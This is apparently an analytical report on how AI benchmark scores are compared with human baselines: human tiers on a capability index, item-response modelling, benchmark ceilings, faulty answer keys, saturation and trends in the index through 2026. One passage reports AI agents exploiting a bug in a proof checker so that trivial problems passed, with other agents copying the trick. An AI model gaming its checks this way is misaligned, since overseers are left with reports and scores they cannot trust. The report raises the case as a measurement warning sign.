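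Testing conditions alone can change how people compare with models. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about images under four conditions, with each participant answering some of the questions under every condition. The image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant liked, and the question came either before the image or only after it. People's accuracy ranged from 66.9% with 80 milliseconds of viewing and the question afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and 6 beat them in the easiest.

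A glimpse is an unfair condition for a general comparison, and Kang and colleagues recommend using the easiest condition as the standard. But even scores from that condition differ a good deal from some published baselines. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while their participants scored at most 60.6% when choosing between two answers. The participants could not zoom in, which probably explains much of the difference. Using the lower figure as "human level" would make models look superhuman for reading details that were too small for the participants to see on the screen.

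Readers usually have no way to check. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced such benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Without this documentation, nobody can repeat the original studies or judge how far to trust their scores, though the studies themselves may have been careful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, the testing conditions, the resources they had, and any differences from the test the model took.

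### People as entries in an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index had no human baseline when it started, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add one in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into tiers of expertise, and entered each tier into the table as if it were an AI model. It then used Ho and colleagues' formula, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, to calculate a capability score for each tier.

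| Tier | Capability | Main human scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 88% on school science questions, 35% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 97% on school arithmetic, 72% on computer use, 40% on MATH, 22% on GPQA Diamond |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81% and 70% on GPQA Diamond, 90% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 80% on a finance benchmark |
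| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on a geography benchmark, 90% on MATH |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81 on this refitted scale, above the domain expert and below the committee. The lab concluded that, on technical and scientific tests, models had passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

The tiers come out in the expected order, but they are based on very little evidence. The top-performer tier represents two people, the best player on the geography benchmark and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The generalists' 40% on MATH comes from one doctoral student in computer science. Both human scores on MATH cover questions of all difficulties, while the models' scores cover only the hardest level. The committee's 80% in finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other rather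 than a test score, and its 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one team solved. The domain expert's 90% on MMLU is an estimate for a hypothetical panel.

The labels are flexible too. When the lab revised its data six months later, it moved the MMLU estimate from "domain expert" to "high school top performer", and the olympiad medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert". Either choice is defensible, but a reader who learns only that a model has reached "expert level" cannot tell which labelling the lab used. The lab also projected that models would reach the top performer tier around October 2027, give or take several months. That interval leaves out uncertainty about where the tier lies, which must be considerable because the tier is based on two scores.

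### How the average person overtook the experts

To get this order, the lab had to remove eight of the 38 benchmarks. The eight include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC-AGI puzzles, and most were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. When the lab put them back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This absurd result follows from two features of the method. First, the groups sat different tests. Researchers mostly give common-sense puzzles to ordinary adults and science exams to specialists, so the average human's scores came mainly from puzzles and the experts' scores mainly from exams. Second, the index bases a benchmark's difficulty on models' performance rather than people's, so adults who solve puzzles that models fail get a high capability score.

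Suppose two tests, a set of visual puzzles and a science exam, each have a slope of 1 in the formula. Models find the puzzles harder, so the puzzles get a difficulty of 3 and the exam gets a difficulty of 2. Ordinary adults take only the puzzles and score 90%. Experts take only the exam and score 70%. The formula gives the adults a capability of 3 + ln(0.9/0.1), or 5.2, and the experts 2 + ln(0.7/0.3), or 2.8. The adults' estimate is much higher, although the two groups have never taken the same test. The table shows how the estimates change as the missing scores are added. Each estimate is the capability that best fits all of a group's scores.

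| Scores in the data | Ordinary adults | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Each group on its own test | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Experts also score 95% on the puzzles | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Adults also score 30% on the exam | 3.3 | 4.7 |

The lab ran a similar experiment with its real data. Wherever average humans had scored above 90%, it assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% and added those scores. Most expert groups then moved above the average human, but the average human's position still seemed too high. The lab suspects that the remaining error comes from lacking average people's scores on hard tests. That is plausible, though the added scores were guesses that partly assumed the desired answer.

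Complete data would restore the order, but the capability number would still be uninformative. In the last row of the example, a capability of 3.3 predicts that ordinary adults will score 57% on the puzzles and 79% on the exam, but they actually score 90% and 30%. A single number cannot describe people who find the puzzles easy and the exam hard if it comes from a scale on which the puzzles are harder than the exam.

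Dropping the eight benchmarks avoids this problem by narrowing the claim. People had an advantage over models on most of the dropped tests, so removing them also raises the models relative to people in general. The lab says that its main results apply to technical and scientific skills, but the headline tiers, "average human" and "domain expert", don't include that limit. A reader of the lab's post objected to the tiers, arguing that average humans, generalists and experts are all still employable, so models cannot have surpassed them in any ordinary sense. The labels hid a more modest finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks.

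Laura Domenech, a research fellow at the lab, replied that the post had warned against taking the tiers as a sign that models could replace anyone at work. But she added that real experts had taken these benchmarks, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. Setting aside the tiers' weak data, she is right that the scores show models outperforming specialists on closed questions. The objection is also correct, because employment depends on much else. A label such as "experts' score on technical exams" would have answered the objection and made it harder to mistake the tier for a limit on what experts, or models, can do.

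### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single ability with four. Each test-taker, whether an AI model or one of nine human tiers, now has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability, along with a difficulty d and a score g that guessing would give:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

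Multidimensional item response theory uses several abilities instead of one, so people can be strong on puzzles and weak on science while a model is the reverse. It is also much better than a single ability at predicting benchmark scores that the lab left out of the fit.

Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six, so many different combinations of abilities and weights explain the scores equally well. As a result, when the lab ran the fit repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs converged on two different sets of abilities. The lab fixed this by adding two assumptions about order.

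The assumption about people is strict. On every ability, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist, a generalist at least as good as an average human, and a committee at least as good as its members. The assumption about AI models is looser. It favors, but does not require, each release in a family being better than the one before. When only the assumption about people was used, the runs still reached different solutions and the predictions did not improve. Adding the assumption about AI models led every run to find the same four abilities and improved the predictions.

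The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The comparisons with people come from the six runs out of ten that gave consistent placements for the human tiers.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Above the average human, near the skilled generalist, below the expert tiers |
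| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Freelance projects, software engineering | Above some lower tiers, near the skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no leading model had taken the main tests |

Direct scores on scientific knowledge also put the best models above experts. Experts got 43% on the hazardous chemistry questions, and the best model got 81%. On GPQA Diamond, experts got 81% and the best model got 95%. The lab takes this as a sign of how broadly models can recall facts, rather than how well they do science.

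The lab also reports that every model on this axis since 2023 is above the human tiers. This is puzzling because when GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, while OpenAI puts the expert baseline at 70%. One possible explanation is that the formula adds the abilities together, so it can attribute the experts' good GPQA scores partly to their fluid intelligence and give them a low value for science. If so, a model can rank above experts on scientific knowledge without beating them on a science test.

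The lab also inferred the experts' lead in fluid intelligence indirectly. Its domain expert tier has no human scores from abstract puzzle benchmarks. STEM graduates, whom the lab counts as generalists, scored 98% on ARC-AGI, and the strict ordering then requires experts to be at least as good. That is a reasonable guess, but the lab did not find it in the data. Models have also advanced since the fit, which does not include GPT-6 Astra's later results on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

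The other four runs used the same four abilities and explained the scores equally well, but placed the human tiers differently. In these runs, the human tiers were much lower on agentic capabilities, so models were about to pass all of them. The tiers were somewhat higher on fluid intelligence, so the best models were below the average human. The data therefore do not even show whether models in August 2026 were above or below an average person on abstract puzzles. Choosing the solution that most runs reached would not resolve this, because a solution reached by more runs is not necessarily more likely to be correct.

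Like a simple average, the formula is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, which gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the results, so that one very weak ability keeps the whole score low. This version seems more realistic for many tasks, but its runs never settled on a stable answer. An intermediate version did, but only under heavy constraints, and it predicted scores less well. With so few scores, these results are weak evidence that real abilities compensate for one another. They may only show that the simpler formula is easier to fit.

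The idea of a human-level ceiling also has a problem that more precise estimates would not fix. On a single axis, a model's place relative to people depends on which benchmarks are kept in the index, as the eight common-sense tests showed. Using four axes reduces this dependence, but nine human tiers on four abilities give 36 human levels. A model can be above some of these levels and below others, in which case there is no single human level at which its abilities could stop. Anyone predicting a ceiling would have to specify both the ability and the group of people.

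### Difficulty measured by people

Another approach sets difficulty by how many people can do a task, so it doesn't depend on what models find hard. Romero and colleagues start from ADeLe's ratings of what each question demands and try to tie the levels to the whole world's population. If a share p of all people could answer a question, its level is −log(p) to some base. With base 10, a question is at level 2 if one person in 100 could answer it, and at level 3 if one in 1,000 could. "Above human level" would then have a definite meaning for each ability, such as success at a level that only one person in 100,000 reaches.

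Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. They describe to the model a group that took the test, give that group's success rate, and ask what rate a different population would have. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's known results from those of one subgroup.

On public reasoning tests, the language models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates. The subgroups' unadjusted rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ordering of questions worse. Predicting a sample's results from one of its subgroups is also much easier than predicting all of humanity's results from a sample of schoolchildren.

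General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considers the extrapolation too fragile for now, so *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses Romero and colleagues' data without it. The lab calculated the level of a pupil at roughly the top 20% from the success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions. It found that language models had passed that level by 2024 on every group of abilities it could compare. The reference group is modest, but its position on the scale is based on the results of pupils who took the test.

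### The missing scores

The most useful new data would come from the same people taking both easy and hard tests. At present, anyone building an index has to assume that a chemistry expert is good at visual puzzles and that an ordinary adult would do badly on GPQA. Both assumptions are probably true, but the size of the differences matters, and measuring it requires giving the same people both kinds of test. Testing separate groups with the same label is a poor substitute, because a "skilled generalist" may be a doctoral student in one study and a qualified annotator in another.

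Each participant could answer a few questions from several benchmarks instead of taking all 38, with enough overlap between participants to link all the benchmarks. The lab asks in particular for experts to take easy and medium tests, average people to take hard ones, and balanced coverage of technical, visual and common-sense skills. The representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose would supply the average people, but it would contain few specialists in any one field, so a study would have to recruit them separately. The study should also test some groups working together, since groups can do much better than their members or no better.

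The researchers should publish answers to individual questions as well as totals. Romero and colleagues found few public datasets with that much detail, and without it nobody can tell whether people and models fail on the same questions. The researchers should also fix people's time, tools and incentives in advance and give the models matching conditions. Such a study would be expensive, since GPQA alone cost about $120,000 to make, with experts earning almost $100 an hour. But it would measure whether experts are at least as good as everyone else at everything, instead of assuming it, and it might show which of the lab's two placements of the human tiers is right.

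## Limits on the highest score a test can show

Scores can level off near human level because a test limits how high they can go, even if it covers the right abilities and researchers chose a fair human baseline. Some limits, such as the adult maximum in the AGI Score, come from the rule for combining results. But most individual tests also have a maximum score, and they become poor measures of ability well before a model reaches it.

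### Precision near the top

Suppose that a test has 200 questions, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1 in the logistic formula of item response theory. A model with ability θ answers each one correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The standard error of its estimated ability, which is roughly how far off the estimate will typically be, is

standard error = 1 / √(200 × p × (1 − p))

The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so the estimate becomes less precise as the model improves.

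| Ability | Expected score | Expected wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.3 | 0.87 |

To measure an ability of 5 as precisely as an ability of 0, the test would need about 7,500 questions of this difficulty instead of 200. If someone could write questions of difficulty 5, 200 of those would be enough.

One more correct answer changes the estimated ability much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Getting 101 questions right instead of 100 raises the estimate by 0.02, while getting 199 right instead of 198 raises it from 4.60 to 5.29. If a model gets all 200 right, the best-fitting ability is infinite. We can then say with 95% confidence that its ability is at least 4.2, but we can't set an upper limit. A model with an ability of 5 would get a perfect score about a quarter of the time, and one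 with an ability of 10 almost every time, so the two could easily tie.

Many questions in real benchmarks are so easy that they don't distinguish between models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and gave them to 114 models, some of them very small. They dropped 1,685 questions because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one.

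### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in a test lower its ceiling further. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and always count against the model, its score cannot exceed 95%, however able it is. Someone who doesn't know about the mistakes and applies the formula above will estimate its ability at no more than ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.

| True ability | Expected score | Ability that the score suggests |
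|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

This is worse than running out of hard questions because the estimate looks precise. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.31 for the model with an ability of 5, so its true ability is seven standard errors above the estimate. If people scored 90% on a sound version of the same test, the model could never appear more than five points better than them.

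Recent audits suggest that 5% is a realistic figure for an average benchmark, though rates vary widely. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% of a culture benchmark to 18.2% of a medical one. Translated tests were especially vulnerable because translation can change which answer is correct. The auditors reviewed only questions that at least one strong model had got wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that all of those models matched.

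A much higher figure comes from MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged 279 of its 1,047 questions (26.6%) as likely errors. One question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed, but that is too few to confirm the overall rate.

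Land and Bikel use the pattern of models' answers to find bad answer keys. They add an upper limit d to each question's curve, so that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the key only with probability d. For an ordinary question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often, and a curve with d = 0 fits better. The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions left after filtering. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. These rates imply that about 6.6% of all the filtered questions are faulty. However, most of the judgments about which questions were faulty came from another model, GPT-5.4, and nearly half of the 6.6% comes from its judgments on questions the method had not flagged.

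A low d can also mean that a question is too hard for every model tested. The scores alone can't always show whether that is the reason or the answer key is wrong, so someone who knows the subject has to check the key. This is hardest for the most difficult tests. Land and Bikel assumed that all the keys in GPQA Diamond were correct because checking them requires specialists.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, used a different screen, which flags a question if stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would explain. It flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA questions, depending on the set of models, and 4% to 8% of MATH questions. A flag is a reason to check a question, and many flags will be false alarms. The screen allows a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, which could account for most of the flags in MATH. On GPQA, the models in the two main sets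 had at most 32 billion parameters, so many of their answers may have been guesses or shared misconceptions.

A wrong answer key does not always lower a model's score, because the model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test in which models pick the better of two replies and people have labeled the correct choice. When a label was confirmed to be wrong, three models disagreed with it 73% to 83% of the time. If a model disagreed with 80% of the wrong labels, the maximum score in the example would rise from 95% to 96%, and the highest ability it could suggest would rise from 2.94 to 3.18, which is still low.

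Some faults raise scores instead. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit that found SWE-bench had accepted incorrect software fixes. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents were working on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A score higher than correct answers could earn is therefore a warning sign. Land and Bikel found that one model built to rate other models' replies matched 78% of the answer keys they had detected as wrong, while similar models matched 38%. They suspect that it had learned from data overlapping the benchmark, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the test.

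### Saturation and stagnation

When the best models have nearly the same score, they may be near the test's limit, or progress may have stalled below it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new training method may start to separate models again. Neither definition mentions people, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from each other.

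To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Here n is the square root of the number of questions, because a few benchmarks are so large that using the full number would make their standard errors tiny. This choice greatly affects the index. The table shows the index for a benchmark of 1,000 questions with top scores of 0.92 and 0.90.

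| | Square root (default) | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| n | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.2 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

When n is set to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the study's 60 text benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation categories. The finding that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation therefore depends heavily on the default n. The ranking from most to least saturated changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The categories can also be misleading, because two models can be statistically indistinguishable on a benchmark with "low" saturation. In the example, R is 1.56 even with all 1,000 questions, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

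The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it depends on the gap between the top models' scores but not on how close those scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling. If the top scores were 0.40 and 0.38, the default index would be 0.97, higher than in the example, although 60% of the marks would still be available. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have stagnated rather than reached their ceiling. Scores that bunch at 95% on a test with a few wrong answers in its key are not evidence of a limit on the models' abilities. Bunching at 40% on a sound test is some evidence that the models currently share a limit, but not that the limit is permanent.

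The most consistent predictors of saturation are a benchmark's age and its number of questions. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend is modest and not statistically significant by itself, but age remained one of the strongest factors when several were analysed together. This may be because developers have had longer to optimise for older tests, but the study cannot establish the cause. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index always gives a lower value for a larger test when the two scores are the same.

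Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a useful effect. Open-ended questions saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts saturated less than others of a similar age.

### Why the ceiling is often near human level

People write most test questions, supply the answers and decide what earns full marks, and each of these steps tends to keep a test's ceiling close to what people can do. The rules for contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, are typical. Every question must have a unique, definite answer that is hard to guess. The answer cannot be a proof, and the difficulty cannot come from computation alone. These rules make marking reliable, but they exclude open problems, whose answers nobody knows, and new proofs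 like the one for the Navier–Stokes problem. They also exclude long calculations, where a machine might be furthest ahead of people.

A test can define full marks so that the highest possible score is exactly human level, as ARC-AGI-3 does. A chart by Margondai and colleagues includes two more such tests, one of simulated office tasks and one of household tasks for robots. The chart puts the human score on both at 100% because the tests' designers chose tasks that people routinely do.

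Writing harder questions is possible but gets expensive. In Esposito and Zhang's model (*The Benchmark Ceiling*, 2026), a question is most useful for telling leading AI models apart when its difficulty is close to their ability, because they all pass much easier questions and all fail much harder ones. Designers therefore have little reason to write questions far beyond the current models' ability, even if they could. As models approach the level of the best specialists, fewer people can write useful questions, and each one costs more.

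The rising cost is an assumption of the model, not a result. Esposito and Zhang support it with expert pay data from micro1, which sells expert labour and so has a commercial interest in experts being scarce. The general point is still plausible.

"Near human level" here means near the combined level of many experts, not the level of one person. When hundreds of specialists each write questions about their own field, with plenty of time and reference books, the highest possible score is above what any individual could reach, and usually well above what people score under a time limit. A question can also be much harder to answer than to write. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. Most benchmarks don't include such questions, so some expert could work out even their hardest ones.

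### Charts with a human line

Charts of AI progress often compress everything above human level into a narrow strip. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) charts benchmark scores over two decades and shows human performance as a single black line, which many models cross by 2024. The line stands for different groups of people on different benchmarks. The accompanying text compares models with average test subjects on many of the benchmarks, but with expert testers on MATH.

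In 2021 Douwe Kiela and colleagues published an influential chart of this kind. It rescales each benchmark so that the first score is at −1 and the human score is at 0:

height = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%. On MATH, early models scored about 5% and a three-time olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. If that 85-point gap is scaled to 1, the room left above the human score is 10/85, or about 0.12. Any curve that reaches the human line will therefore flatten just above it.

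The flattening happens even if ability keeps rising at a constant rate. The next table shows a model family that gains two units of ability every year. The test has difficulty 0 and slope 1, and people score 90% on it.

| Year | Ability | Score | Height on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | −1.00 |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | −0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | −0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.11 |
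| 6 | 7 | 99.9% | 0.12 |

A human score of 90% corresponds to an ability of 2.2. The models start 5.2 units below this level and end 4.8 units above it, but on the chart the distance below looks eight times as large as the distance above. If the answer key were wrong on 5% of questions, the curve could not rise above 0.06.

How far above the human line a model can score also depends on which human baseline the chart uses. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39%, and the two expert baselines are 81% and 70%. With the 81% baseline, a perfect score is 0.45 above the line, and a score of 95% is 0.33 above it. With the 70% baseline, those heights are 0.97 and 0.81.

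Plotting the logarithm of the odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), would make the imaginary family's progress a straight line again. But it would not correct errors in the answer key, and near the top it would magnify the noise from one or two answers. Margondai and colleagues avoid rescaling by showing the human and AI scores for each benchmark separately, and they warn against comparing across benchmarks. This is clearer, but each test still has its own ceiling.

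### Letting models write and attack the questions

According to Genewein and colleagues, building a finite, practical test of general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem. One approach they suggest is to automate test writing. Another is to give AI systems open-ended goals, such as scientific progress, which have no top score but produce results slowly and irregularly.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) have models write the questions. They want a test that still works when people can no longer solve the problems or check a whole solution. Their method relies on the fact that confirming a specific mistake is often much easier than confirming that a long proof has none. Someone who cannot follow a fifty-page proof may still see that a counterexample refutes one step.

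A model writes a question and its own answer. The question enters the test only if no other model can show that it is badly posed or that the author's answer is wrong. The other models then answer it, and the author looks for errors in their answers. If the author reports an error, a panel of models judges that claim, and people decide whenever the panel is not unanimous. An answer counts as correct if nobody has proved an error in it. A statistical model uses the outcomes to estimate how good each model is at answering questions and at writing hard ones.

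Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions in this way and produced 2,464 answers to each other's questions. The human judging took about 90 hours. The models' ranking agreed well with their rankings on conventional mathematics competitions (a rank correlation of 0.85 with AIME 2025). Scores from some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the others, while always predicting the more common outcome was correct for 65%.

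Marro and colleagues designed the method for disputes that people cannot judge, but people could still judge the disputes in this experiment. To approximate the intended situation, the researchers replaced the human judges with weak models. The rankings hardly changed even when the judge was GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions. This is encouraging evidence that a judge can be much weaker than the models it judges, at least for mathematics in 2025.

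An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was below 0.5% for pairs of leading models, which may make fewer errors or may make the same ones. The method also works only in subjects where someone can point to a particular mistake, which excludes many kinds of judgement.

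A model far ahead of its rivals still couldn't show its full ability, because it answers only questions that other models wrote and had to answer themselves, with answers that survived criticism. Unless those models build questions backwards from a known answer, the difficulty stops at roughly the level of the second-best model. The method replaces a limit set by people with one set by the other models in the test, which is an improvement only once those models are better than the people who write tests.

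### Using transcripts of easy questions

Two models that both score 100% may have reached their answers in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether a transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, can show which model is more able. The researchers sorted questions into hard ones and easy ones, which the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the hard questions, using only transcripts of those newer models solving easy ones.

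The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used scores alone. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and so assumed no progress. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

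The errors did not grow when the new models were further ahead of the old ones, as a test of strong models requires. But when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the method badly underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding their reasoning from the judge reduced the squared error by only about half. A new kind of model may solve easy problems in ways the judge has not learned to recognise as a sign of ability, so the method is least reliable when there is a sudden jump.

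Developers often keep their models' reasoning secret. Predictions made without it were worse in three of the four areas, though they still beat the baseline for all six closed models in a separate coding test. The method also needs earlier models of known ability for comparison, and their abilities have to be measured with questions hard enough to separate them. Transcripts can therefore keep a saturated test useful for longer, but harder tests are still needed.

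### Difficulty measured in bits

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) generates questions whose difficulty he can estimate before anyone has solved them. Each question asks for the continuation of a sequence produced by a rule. For example, "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element" gives H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and so on. The rule is easy to follow but harder to discover from the letters. Someone who had seen only the first six letters might think that they repeat, so the test shows enough of the sequence to exclude every other rule of similar simplicity.

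Like Legg and Hutter's weights, the measure of difficulty depends on the length of the shortest program that does the job. Here the programs are hints in ordinary English and the computer is a language model:

difficulty = smallest value of (cost of the hint in bits + log₂ of the number of tokens needed to use it)

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. A hint uses more bits when the reference model gives it a lower probability after seeing the sequence. Each extra bit doubles the expected search, so a question that is ten bits harder takes about a thousand times as much searching.

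A language model proposed 151 sequences. Of these, 107 had rules that gave consistent results, and 71 of those had only one reasonable continuation. A small reference model, Qwen3-14B, continued 51 of the 71 correctly when given a hint. Twelve models then took the test without hints. Their success fell as estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79, compared with −0.68 for a simpler measure of how unusual the visible part of the sequence was. For the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted chance of success drops below a third at 190 bits of estimated difficulty, and the hardest question is at 380 bits. A 14-billion-parameter model given hints could therefore be used to validate questions well beyond the reach of one of the leading models of mid-2026.

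There are few questions in that upper range, and its size depends on the reference model. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the hardest certified question was at 190 bits, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate would fall to a third only at 283 bits, so that version of the test had no questions hard enough to reach that point. The difficulties are also upper estimates, because the search for hints may have missed one that takes fewer bits. The test also measures only one ability, continuing sequences that are mostly about Western culture and in English.

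Genewein and colleagues suggest that a related test, SuperARC, might lead to benchmarks that never saturate. Hernández-Orallo, whose own test competes with SuperARC, objects that it uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences and does not check whether another continuation would be equally reasonable. If so, some good answers may be marked wrong, as they would be with a faulty answer key.

No people took Hernández-Orallo's test, so nobody knows how many bits a mathematician or an ordinary adult could score. The test can show that one model scores 50 bits higher than another, but not whether either is above human level.

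## Reading a plateau in scores over time

A single score can't support the claim that successive models stop improving near human level, because the claim is about a series of models. A series of scores on one test can't support it either, because scores flatten near the test's maximum even if models keep improving. Researchers therefore need a measure that still reflects improvement after scores on individual tests approach their maximum.

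An index that combines many benchmarks can show steady improvement even when scores on one test level off. Suppose that three tests have difficulties of 0, 3 and 6 in the logistic formula, each with a slope of 1, and that three successive models have abilities of 0, 3 and 6. On the easiest test the models score 50%, 95% and 99.8%, which looks like a plateau. On the hardest they score 0.2%, 5% and 50%, which looks like a sudden take-off. An index fitted to all nine scores shows two equal gains in ability. But this works only while researchers keep adding harder tests. A model with an ability of 9 would score at least 95% on all three, so the index could barely distinguish it from stronger models.

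### Growth of the index up to November 2026

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 points on the current scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rise was close to a straight line, even though the fit does not use release dates.

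They also looked for a change in the growth rate and found one in April 2024, when it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures and judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted the results of later models. Three of the measures had sped up: the index, the length of software task that models can complete, and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines described each of these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

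That analysis was better suited to finding an acceleration than a plateau. Two of its eight candidate curves could bend either way, the other six were straight or accelerating, and none levelled off gradually. The three measures that sped up also consist largely of mathematics and programming, and abilities that are harder to grade may have grown more slowly.

Epoch AI's latest published trend, based on data from 1 September 2026, shows growth of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. There is no sign of slowing within the later period. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

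Since then the index has, if anything, risen faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch's trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so the record was at the top of the expected range. One model is weak evidence of an acceleration, and Epoch changed its statistical method at about the same time (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But a score six points above the trend is hard to reconcile with a plateau that has already begun.

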